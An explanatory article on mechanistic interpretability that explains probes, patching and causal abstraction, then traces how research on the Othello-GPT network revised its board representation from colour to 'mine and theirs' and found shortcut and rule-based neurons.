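# Documented cases where trained networks used algorithms researchers did not anticipate

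## What does it mean to say that a network uses an algorithm?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the training data and a measure of success. An automatic training process then adjusts the weights in many small steps that tend to improve the score. Nobody writes down a procedure for the task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns, but not what it learns. So when a network adds two numbers correctly, or plays only legal moves in a board game, even its makers do not know what method it uses. Researchers have to look for the method after training ends, and their field is called mechanistic interpretability.

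Researchers usually have some guess about what they will find when they examine a network, and in several well-studied cases the guess was wrong or incomplete. These networks play Othello, chess or Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, multiply permutations, or produce text and do arithmetic in the process.

When researchers say that a network uses an algorithm, they mean that the steps by which it turns its input into its output can be described in terms of meaningful quantities. Anyone with the weights can already list every multiplication the network performs, but Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that such a list, however exact, would be useless for explaining why the network behaves as it does.

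### The parts of a transformer

Many of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. Picture a very small one. Its input is two digits and an equals sign, such as "7 5 =", and its output is the word "even" or "odd", depending on the sum. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the right output is "even". (The network is imaginary, but it has the same kinds of parts as the real ones.)

At each of the three positions, the transformer keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the symbol at that position, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention heads copy information between positions. In the example, they copy information about the 7 and the 5 to the equals sign, where the network must produce its answer. MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons work within a single position. Each one fires on some pattern in the stream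 and adds a fixed vector to it. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the equals sign into a score, called a logit, for each possible output, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change from input to input. Because heads and neurons only add to the stream, its final value is, apart from some rescaling, the sum of each part's contribution, and researchers can inspect these contributions one at a time.

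### One answer, two algorithms

There are at least two sensible ways to do the even-or-odd task. One is to add the digits and check whether the total is even. The other is to check whether each digit is odd or even, without adding them, and answer "even" if the two match. For example, 7 and 5 are both odd, so the answer is "even". The two algorithms give the same answers on all hundred pairs of digits, so no test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart. They differ only in the intermediate quantities they compute. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) includes such quantities in its definition of an algorithm, which consists of input, intermediate and output variables, with a rule that computes each variable from earlier ones.

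Suppose the imaginary network uses the matching method. At the equals sign, its attention heads write a value for each of the two digits into the residual stream, +1 if the digit is even and −1 if it is odd, using a separate direction for each digit. One MLP neuron fires only when both values are +1, and another fires only when both are −1. If either neuron fires, it raises the logit of "even" above that of "odd". Otherwise, the logit of "odd" is higher.

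The signs are a representation, the way the network stores a quantity in its activations. The algorithm is the comparison of those signs. A researcher can identify the representation correctly and still be wrong about the algorithm, because different procedures can use the same stored quantity.

### Numbers on a circle

Networks that handle numbers often store them as points on a circle. For a chosen period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360 × n/T degrees. With period 10, the number 7 is seven tenths of the way round, at 252 degrees. Its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle, about −0.31 and −0.95, and researchers call such a pair a Fourier feature. The numbers 17 and 27 fall on the same point as 7, so this circle records only the last digit, and 9 and 0 are neighbours.

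With a different period, the angle gives different information about the number. With period 2, the 7 goes around three and a half times and stops at 180 degrees, as does every odd number, while every even number stops at 0. The imaginary network's +1 and −1 are the cosines of these two angles. Circles also suit arithmetic that wraps around, because adding two angles adds the numbers and discards whole turns. The "clock algorithm" is based on this idea.

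The imaginary network's stream at the equals sign could also hold a circle of period 10 for each digit, with a radius of 4. In this version, the attention heads happen to copy these circles along with the signs, and no neuron reacts to them.

### Reading a quantity out of the activations

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data points spread most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. Barez and colleagues mention an early use from 1991, when Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. If a researcher studying the imaginary network holds the second digit fixed, runs the first through all ten values and plots the activations along the top two components, the ten points will form a ring.

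The network does not do its arithmetic with angles, although the ring makes it look that way. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, regardless of how later layers use them. The ring ranks first because its variance is 8 along each of its two axes, compared with 1 for the sign.

Linear probes are more targeted. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read one chosen quantity from a weighted sum of the activations. In the example, a probe can read whether the first digit is even, and it can read the digit itself from the circle. But a linear probe applied just before the MLP neurons cannot exceed 75% accuracy at reading whether the *sum* is even. The two signs put every input at one of the four corners of a square, with the even-sum inputs at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates those corners from the other two.

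A nonlinear probe, which is itself a small network, gets 100% by comparing the signs, which the imaginary network has not yet done at that point. The answer can be computed from the activations, but the probe is doing the computing. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using the simplest probe that works. They also recommend a control in which the probe must learn random labels, which shows how much of its accuracy comes from its own capacity.

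A gap between the two kinds of probe can also mean that the researcher probed for the wrong quantity. Linear probes fail on the sum but succeed on each digit. Similarly, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got a linear probe to work on the Othello network by labeling pieces "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

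### Testing whether the network uses it

Millière and Buckner compare probing a network to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. This might succeed with good enough equipment, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity inside the network and see whether the output changes.

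Activation patching does this by replacing some activations with those from another input. For example, we can run the imaginary network on "4 5 =" and save its activations, then run it on "7 5 =" but overwrite the circle for the first digit with the saved one. The answer stays "even". If the network were adding the digits on its circles, it should have answered "odd", because 4 + 5 = 9. If we instead overwrite only the first digit's sign, the answer flips to "odd", as it should if the network uses the matching method.

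Ablation removes part of the network or sets it to its average value. Setting the circles to their average changes nothing. Setting the first digit's sign to its average, 0, stops both neurons from ever firing, so the network always answers "odd" and is right half the time.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a stricter sense of "representation" than storing information. The activations must carry information about a quantity, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to get the quantity wrong. The sign meets all three requirements. In the patched run, it marks 7 as even, and the final answer is wrong in exactly the way this error would cause. The circle meets only the first requirement.

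Real networks show the same gap, though less cleanly. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the network has to predict which kind of bracket closes next. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of the nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions the probe had found did not reduce accuracy. The network relied much more on the attention link from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it must match. Blocking that link cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about 1. Further interventions inside the attention mechanism indicated that the depth signal still has some use, because it helps to direct that link.

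Language models, too, can fail to use information they contain. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model gave a wrong answer and found that a linear probe on the last layer still identified the right one 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. A failed probe is also poor evidence that a network doesn't use a quantity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects and found that patching some middle-layer activations changed the network's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

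Interventions can also mislead. An ablation may change nothing because the network holds a second copy of the information or has another route to the answer. It may also hurt performance merely by pushing the activations into an abnormal state. In the bracket networks, removing *random* directions did substantial damage, while removing the same number of directions for distance (how far apart two brackets lie in the nesting) did almost none. The most convincing experiments are those in which researchers predict the specific wrong answer an intervention will cause, and the network then gives that answer.

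### When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

Flipping one sign tests one variable, and the theory of causal abstraction extends the idea to a whole algorithm. Geiger and colleagues argue that a network implements an algorithm if researchers can match parts of the network to the algorithm's variables so that changing a part always has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. Their main example is a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether both pairs consist of identical objects. Psychologists had proposed an algorithm that compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. No separate groups of neurons corresponded to those two results, but rotating the layer's coordinates was enough to reveal the match.

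Whether a network matches an algorithm depends on which mappings between the two are allowed. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any mapping is allowed then, under fairly mild assumptions, every network matches every algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that under a sufficiently flexible mapping the models' responses to patching agreed perfectly with an algorithm for a sentence-completion task.

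Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition, but they give up the idea that every true claim of implementation explains something. A good explanation should also help predict what the network will do with untried inputs, and a convoluted mapping is unlikely to do that. Most researchers use linear mappings, and one of Sutter's own results gives some support to this practice. As training went on, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match, which would be odd if the simplicity of a match had nothing to do with the network.

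This debate has not produced an agreed standard. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires an explanation to supply both a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its place in the network, and then asks whether only one such explanation fits. Explanations also usually fit only partially. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit (the parts of a network that together carry out one task) typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar and Magliacane (2025) respond to poor fits by combining several simple algorithms, and find a trade-off between how many inputs the combination covers and how faithfully it describes the network. Several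 accounts of real networks have also been revised twice already. For these reasons, "better-supported account" is a safer phrase than "the true algorithm".

### What counts as a case

In the strict kind of case, researchers published a hypothesis about how a particular network works, and later work replaced or corrected it in an important respect. The Othello network is an example. Both accounts are published, so anyone can check which experiments provided evidence against the older one.

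In the looser kind of case, evidence from inside a network contradicted a common expectation, such as "a chess network only matches patterns". These cases need more caution, because an expectation that nobody wrote down is easy to exaggerate afterwards. Sometimes researchers report what they had expected. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers set out to show that the company's model Claude does not plan ahead when it writes rhyming verse. They expected it to improvise until the end of the line and pick a rhyme there, but found that the concept "rabbit" was already active before the line began, as a candidate for its last word. When they suppressed the concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green" instead, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

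A network's algorithm can surprise researchers in four ways. The network may use different variables than researchers expected, as in Othello. It may follow a different procedure, as the imaginary network does when it compares signs without computing a sum. It may use several procedures in parallel instead of a single one. Anthropic reports that Claude adds two numbers this way, with one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. Or the network may contain a procedure that researchers thought it lacked, such as planning in a model that produces one word at a time.

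## Does the Othello network see black and white, or mine and theirs?

Othello is a board game for two players, black and white, on an 8 × 8 grid. Four discs fill the central squares at the start, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

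This rule makes it hard to follow the board from a list of moves. Suppose D4 and E5 start black, and D5 and E4 start white. Black opens at C5, which traps D5 against E5 and turns it black. White answers at C6, which traps D5 diagonally against E4 and turns it white again. D5 does not appear in the list "C5, C6", but the disc there has changed colour twice and may change many more times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on such lists. The network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each and a residual stream of 512 numbers. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) puts its size at 25.3 million weights. Its vocabulary is 60 symbols, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours, whose turn it is, or that there is a board. The training data were 20 million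 games in which both sides picked legal moves at random, so the network learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones.

After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before. It had not just memorised games. The team trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games, and that copy still erred only 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data. These results left open whether the network used a long list of correlations between moves or worked out the position on the board.

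### Probes for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than their 26.7% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with two layers were wrong on only 1.7%. On the random network they were still wrong on about 25%, so they were not simply working out the whole board from the raw moves.

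The team then tested whether the network uses this information. They picked one square and changed the activations in small steps, each in the direction that most raised the nonlinear probe's score for a different colour. This is gradient descent, the method used to train networks, applied to the activations instead of the weights. They repeated the edit at several successive layers, because later layers otherwise restore information from before the edit. If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's nine highest-probability moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out.

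The edit cut the average number of errors in the network's predictions, scored against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Familiar sequences of moves would have been little help there. The paper concluded that Othello-GPT has an internal board that affects its moves, and that this representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

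### Features as directions

That second conclusion worried people who study the insides of networks. Many of them work from the linear representation hypothesis, which Nanda and colleagues trace to a 2013 paper on word vectors. Under this hypothesis, a network stores each meaningful quantity, or feature, as a direction in its activations. A weighted sum of the activations can then recover the feature's value, and adding a multiple of the direction can change it.

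There is good reason to expect this in a transformer, because every neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the residual stream and so can directly use a feature stored along a direction. The stream is itself a sum, so any linear readout, unlike a nonlinear one, splits into one contribution per part, which lets researchers trace where a feature came from.

In his March 2023 blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda considered two explanations for the probe results. The network might store the board nonlinearly and compute with it in that form, or it might store simpler features linearly, which the nonlinear probe then combined into colours. He thought the second explanation more likely, but counted the successful edits as moderate evidence against it. He wrote that a truly nonlinear board representation would have contradicted many of his beliefs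 about networks and made him more pessimistic about the whole field.

Other researchers also disagreed about whether the representation was linear. Nanda learned afterwards that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original Othello paper, had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

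### Neurons that fire on alternate moves

Nanda got his main results in about 20 hours over a weekend. He started from one arbitrary game rather than a theory about turns. He cut the game off after 30 moves and changed only the last one, which made the square he labelled C0 (he numbers columns from zero) illegal instead of legal. He then patched activations from the original run into the altered one, neuron by neuron, to see which would restore the high logit for C0. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored 75% of it.

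Next he looked at the 30 or so positions, out of about 3,000, where this neuron fired most strongly. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white disc on E2, and others had the reverse. Within each game the neuron fired on alternate moves, but in some games these were black's turns and in others white's.

No rule about fixed colours fits this pattern. But when he reversed the colours on every other move, the positions agreed, with an opponent's disc on D1 and a disc of the player about to move on E2. C0, D1 and E2 are adjacent squares on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move if it is empty.

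He then wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". He trained one linear probe only on odd-numbered moves, when black is to play, and another only on even-numbered moves. Both decoded the board almost perfectly. They were near negations of each other, so the direction that represents black on odd moves represents white on even ones. The odd-move probe worked fairly well on even moves once he swapped its black and white answers. A single probe trained on all moves must use one direction for both cases, and the two opposite directions cancel.

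### Colour as a product of two signs

The opening from the start of this section shows how the two ways of labelling a disc differ. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move.

| Moves so far | Player to move | D4 | E4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | black | black, mine | white, theirs | white, theirs |
| C5 | white | black, theirs | white, mine | black, theirs |
| C5, C6 | black | black, mine | white, theirs | white, theirs |

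D4 stays black throughout, but its label changes with every move. D5 changes colour twice and stays "theirs".

Suppose the network stores a number *m* for each disc, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and a number *p* for the turn, +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then *m* × *p*, where +1 means black and −1 means white. After C5, for example, D4 has *m* = −1 and *p* = −1, so *m* × *p* is +1, black.

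A linear probe for colour can only compute a weighted sum, *am* + *bp* + *k*, and answer "black" if the result is positive. To be right every time, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- mine, black to move (a black disc): *a* + *b* + *k* > 0
- theirs, white to move (a black disc): −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0
- theirs, black to move (a white disc): −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0
- mine, white to move (a white disc): *a* − *b* + *k* < 0

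Adding the two conditions for black discs gives 2*k* > 0, and adding the two for white discs gives 2*k* < 0, so no choice of weights can satisfy both. The imaginary even-or-odd network had the same problem.

A weighted sum could still get three of the four cases right, but an ordinary probe does worse, because its training minimises a penalty that grows with confidence in wrong answers instead of directly maximising accuracy. If the four cases are equally common, the penalty is smallest when *a*, *b* and *k* are all zero, so the probe predicts a disc's colour no better than a coin toss.

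Empty squares don't pose this problem. A square outside the centre is empty exactly when its symbol is missing from the list of moves, and Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention heads. Averaged over a game, about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of the other 53% at random should therefore score about 47 + 26.5 = 73.5%.

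Linear colour probes score very close to this. In the paper by Li and colleagues, they scored 73.3% on a random network, presumably because even random weights pass along which moves have occurred, and 79.6% on the trained network. Later papers report about 75% on the trained network. Part of the small surplus probably arises because whoever has just moved has just gained discs, so when black is to move, a disc is a little more likely to be white.

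Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured a baseline for such scores. He trained a simple predictor on the board as it would look if no disc ever turned over, which requires only a record of who played where. The predictor got 80% of squares right. His linear colour probe on Othello-GPT got 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network computes flips.

Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe did better because it combined "this disc is mine" with "I am playing white" to get the disc's colour, which a small network can do by multiplying two signs. The control with random weights does not rule this out. It shows that the probe could not compute the entire board from raw moves, but the probe could still have done this last step itself.

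### Testing "mine" and "theirs"

The blog post tested edits on only a few positions, and some of those edits needed adjustment by hand. Nanda and colleagues, now including Wattenberg, then ran systematic experiments on the same network. They trained a single linear probe on all moves with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across layers.

| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
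|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, random network | – | 34–37% |
| Most common contents of that square at that move | black, white, empty | 62% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 62–75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 63–98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

With the new labels, the simpler probe beats the more powerful one. The 35% figure for the random network is odd, because a properly trained probe should do at least as well as always answering "empty", which would score about 47%. Li and colleagues also got more than twice that 35% from their random network. This doesn't affect the main comparison, which is between two sets of labels on the same trained network.

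The edits also became simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, the researchers added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer, instead of repeatedly adjusting activations by gradient descent as the older nonlinear method did. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors was 2.72 with no edit, 0.12 with the older method and 0.10 with vector addition. For erasing a disc, the averages were 2.73, 0.11 and 0.02.

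Adding a fixed vector works as well as gradient descent, which is good evidence that later layers use the vector's direction itself. Gradient descent can search all 512 dimensions for some change that produces the wanted result, so it could succeed by accident, which is much less likely with a fixed vector.

Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that fit the new labels. Some attended only to earlier moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's, so each head switched between odd and even positions at every step. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own copy of the network and found that nearly all the heads in its third and fourth layers were of these two kinds. Such a head can gather one player's moves by attending to every second position, without information about which player is black.

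### What the original paper got right

Nanda and colleagues wrote that their results do not contradict the earlier work, and they are right about its main claim. Othello-GPT has an internal board, and changing that board changes its moves as the rules require. The newer experiments strengthen this claim because they reach the same result with tools that are less likely to have created it.

The mistake was to describe the discs by colour, because legality in Othello doesn't depend on colour as such. If all the discs swapped colours and the turn passed to the other side, the legal moves would be the same. A network that has to predict moves for both players can therefore use the same neurons for both if it labels each disc as belonging to the player to move or the opponent. People looking at a board naturally label the discs black and white, and Nanda and colleagues called the episode an example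 of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

The original edits targeted a disc's color instead of its owner, but they still worked. The turn is fixed at any given position, so changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner. Gradient descent through the nonlinear probe probably moved the activations along the "mine" direction without anyone noticing.

The network does still store *colour* nonlinearly. This makes some people suspicious of the whole dispute, since enough freedom to relabel things could perhaps make any representation look linear. Nanda and colleagues raise this point themselves, using a hypothetical neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but gravity depends on the squared distance, so one could equally say that it linearly represents the quantity that matters. They conclude that what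 counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

In Othello, however, the network's own parts favour one set of labels. Neuron 1393 responds to the same pattern of owners whether black or white is to move, and the heads sort moves by player relative to the turn. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) adds a further test. After training an owner probe with 99.4% accuracy at layer 5, the researchers deleted its directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe scored 33%, no better than guessing among three options. So at that layer there seems to be no spare linear copy of the board, in any labels equivalent to these. (The test says nothing about copies that only a nonlinear probe could read.)

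### The same coding in other networks

The result also holds in another copy of the network, trained by Hazineh and colleagues, where linear probes reached at most 75.8% accuracy for black and white and 99.5% for mine and yours. Garg tested the original network again and got 99% for owner with a linear probe. His nonlinear colour probe reached only 89%, less than in earlier papers, and he notes that he trained on fewer positions, about 4,700 per square. The owner probe did well on the same small sample, as one would expect if it only has to read one quantity while the colour probe must also learn to combine two.

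Hazineh and colleagues also trained much smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from it about as accurately as from the first layer of the large network (roughly 91%). But editing this board representation did not change the predicted moves to match, so the small network contains the information but doesn't use it the way the large one does. This is not very surprising, because the network computes only a final weighted sum after its single layer, and legality depends on combinations of squares. In a network with four layers and one head, edits worked much as they did in the large network.

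Even in the full network, their edits succeeded mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. The edits had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probes were most accurate there. The researchers suggest that the network has already used the board state before those layers, and that it may rely on shortcuts late in the game.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. They then compared the models using a method from machine translation rather than probes. The method looks for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The models' representations matched closely, with up to 99% accuracy even when the method received no paired examples. This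 is evidence that different architectures learn similar representations of the board. It doesn't directly show how the models label the pieces, because the comparison didn't test whether "mine and yours" fits better than "black and white".

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) includes a variant of Othello in which trapped discs disappear instead of turning over, so no disc ever changes colour. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked there too, and adding the probe directions steered the predicted moves. Labelling discs by owner therefore seems to be tied to taking turns rather than to flipping discs.

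Evidence from chess, where pieces never change colour, supports the same conclusion. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) used linear probes to sort each square into 13 classes, one for blank and one for each kind of piece on each side. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), linear probes on these models worked only when the pieces were labelled mine and yours, not white and black. Nanda mentions a similar finding by Haoxing Du in networks that play Go.

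Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) added detail to the owner account in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. An ordinary linear probe for the board learns 192 directions independently, three for each of the 64 squares. They tested whether these directions share a common structure, using a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each possible content. It builds the direction for "D4 is mine", for example, by combining the vector for D4 with the vector for "mine". Like the ordinary probe, it reached 99% accuracy, but with only 57.5% as many adjustable numbers. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board were visible, and edits based on the new probe worked.

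The board representation is still linear on this account, because each combined direction is applied to the activations as a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues could recover the older probe's directions from their own, and they suggest that separate directions may be projections of a more structured representation. The evidence for this suggestion is weaker, because edits with the ordinary directions worked about as well. These experiments therefore don't show that the network itself represents the board with separate vectors for squares and owners.

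## Does the Othello network always work out the board before choosing moves?

Once researchers knew that Othello-GPT stores a representation of the board and uses it, the natural guess was that the earlier layers work out who owns each square and the later layers use that to determine the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* still describes the network this way when it reviews earlier work.

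One experiment gives good evidence that the network works out the board before choosing moves. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a copy of the network and overwrote its whole residual stream partway through a run. He took a board from a different game and ran a linear probe backwards to calculate replacement activations that the probe would decode as that board. The overwrite destroyed everything in the stream that the probe doesn't capture, yet the predicted moves were close to the legal moves on the new board.

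Over about 28,000 such swaps, the swap worked best when he made it after layer 4 or 5. When he swapped earlier, the network mostly restored the real board, presumably because attention kept bringing in information from the real moves. When he swapped later, the new vector lacked the results of work the network had already done on legal moves. A network that computes the board first and the moves second should behave like this.

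### Building the board

The network can easily identify empty squares because it only needs a record of which squares have been played. Nanda and colleagues calculated from the weights what each first-layer attention head writes when it copies a given move to later positions. They then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the probe's "empty" direction for the same square, where 1 means the two point the same way and −1 means they point in opposite ways. The average over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, so the heads in effect mark a square as played by writing nearly the opposite of "empty".

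The network also gets information from heads that attend only to one player's moves. In the first layer, heads 4 and 7 attend to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and heads 1, 3 and 8 attend to the opponent's. Together they can supply who placed each disc, which gives the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped. Garg used that board as a baseline for his probes. Working out the actual board also requires working out which discs have been flipped.

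Tracking flips is hard for a transformer because it can't pass a finished board from one move to the next, as a person would. A head in layer 3 can read only what earlier positions contain at that depth, and their boards are not finished until a few layers later. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take about 60 layers, one for each move of a full game, but Othello-GPT has only eight.

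They were therefore surprised to find a "flipped" feature, a direction for each square that marks whether its disc has just turned over. A linear probe for it reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 97 out of 100 in the later layers. To test whether the network uses the feature, they picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486, a clear effect, though weaker than editing the owner directly.

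A list of flips is the difference between the old board and the new one, so it looks like part of the move-by-move procedure that the network cannot carry out. Nanda and colleagues call it a hint about the rest of the circuit. Whatever that circuit is, it has to compute which discs flip before a reliable board is available.

Baldwin's experiments on whose turn it is also show that the network works out the board over several layers. He found a direction in the network's activations that represents which colour moves next and, in one example, reversed it after layer 1. The network's representation of the board changed over the following layers to match the new turn, but the match was imperfect, and the network predicted two illegal moves.

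The network also performs fairly well when a player has no legal move and must pass. A pass breaks the alternation between players, and nothing in the input marks it. Garg found that the top prediction was still legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. Heads that only switch between odd and even moves would lose track of whose turn it is after a pass, so the network probably has another way to track turns as well.

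### Moves that come before the board

If the network always worked out the board before choosing moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. For each position in the game, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which a linear probe read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final readout to every layer to find the first one that ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this happened more often as the game went on.

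The comparison is slightly too strict about the board, because a single misread square counts as a failure, even in an irrelevant corner. Looser tests required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal. Even then, the network often worked out the moves before the board in positions late in the game.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network takes a shortcut when the board is nearly full, because an empty square is then more likely to be a legal move. The network represents which squares are empty from its first layer onward, so it can use that information to predict legal moves fairly well. A few simple checks would improve the prediction. For example, an empty square whose neighbours all belong to the player about to move can't be legal, because a trapped line must begin with an opposing disc next to the new one. They mention "surrounded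 by mine" and "on the border" as features the network might combine with "empty", but they did not locate a circuit that does this.

The network's internal board still affects its moves late in the game. When researchers edited this board in 1,000 positions after move 30, the average number of errors was 0.112, against 1.988 with no edit. A network that relied only on the shortcut would have ignored most of these edits. Hazineh and colleagues had less success with late edits, but they used a different copy of the network. Two circuits may run side by side, or the early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers correct using the board.

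It is also unclear why the network would need a shortcut. The probes become less accurate near the end of the game, which could mean that the network uses a shortcut instead of computing the full board, or that it computes the board incorrectly. *From States to Dynamics* found that the total probability on illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the very low error rates reported elsewhere, which count only the top prediction. The rise fits better with the second explanation, since a shortcut that worked as well as the board would not make the predictions worse.

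### Many local rules

In 2024 Lin and co-authors, a group of student researchers, looked at how individual neurons build the board and choose the moves. They conjectured that the network decides who owns a square by adding up a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each cover a small part of the board, rather than by using a compact procedure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives one of their examples in her essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). An early neuron follows the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should move towards "theirs".

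The table shows this rule applied to three positions. The labels are from the perspective of the player who moves next, so the disc at A4 is "theirs".

| B4, C4, D4 before the move at A4 | B4, C4, D4 after it | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| mine, mine, theirs | theirs, theirs, theirs | right on all three |
| mine, theirs, mine | theirs, theirs, mine | wrong on D4 |
| theirs, mine, mine | theirs, mine, mine | wrong on C4 and D4 |

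In the last position the new disc lands beside another disc of its own colour, so nothing in that row flips. The rule misses this because it checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, and an early layer lacks reliable information about who owns them. The rule is still a reasonable guess, because the disc at A4 must have trapped something, only five lines lead away from that square, and a line that starts with two occupied squares is a good candidate. According to Mitchell, such rules are sometimes wrong and sometimes contradict each other, but together they almost always produce the right board.

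Lin and co-authors also found neurons in the later layers that respond to patterns that make a move legal. Neuron 1393, which led Nanda to the "mine" and "theirs" labels, responds to one such pattern. There are 960 of these patterns, counting every direction and length of line from the 60 playable squares. Each layer has 2,048 MLP neurons, enough for a separate neuron for every pattern.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates the search for these rules. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree on 6,000 games to predict how strongly the neuron fires. Each tree could apply up to four yes-or-no tests in a row, chosen from 320 about who owns each square, which square was just played and which discs just flipped. Each path that ends in strong firing is a rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", and a neuron can have several.

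In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. A stricter cutoff would lower this share. Deeper trees might raise it, because a pattern with five squares needs five conditions and these trees could check only four.

The researchers then replaced the outputs of the well-explained neurons with those of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, performance dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. So the trees capture most of what these neurons contribute.

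The researchers also ran a more specific test of whether neurons do the job their rules describe. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make it legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons that matched one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other. The square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of positions with the matching pattern and 9% of positions with the other. Without the 12 squares next to the centre, where the method worked poorly, the figures were 34% and 8%.

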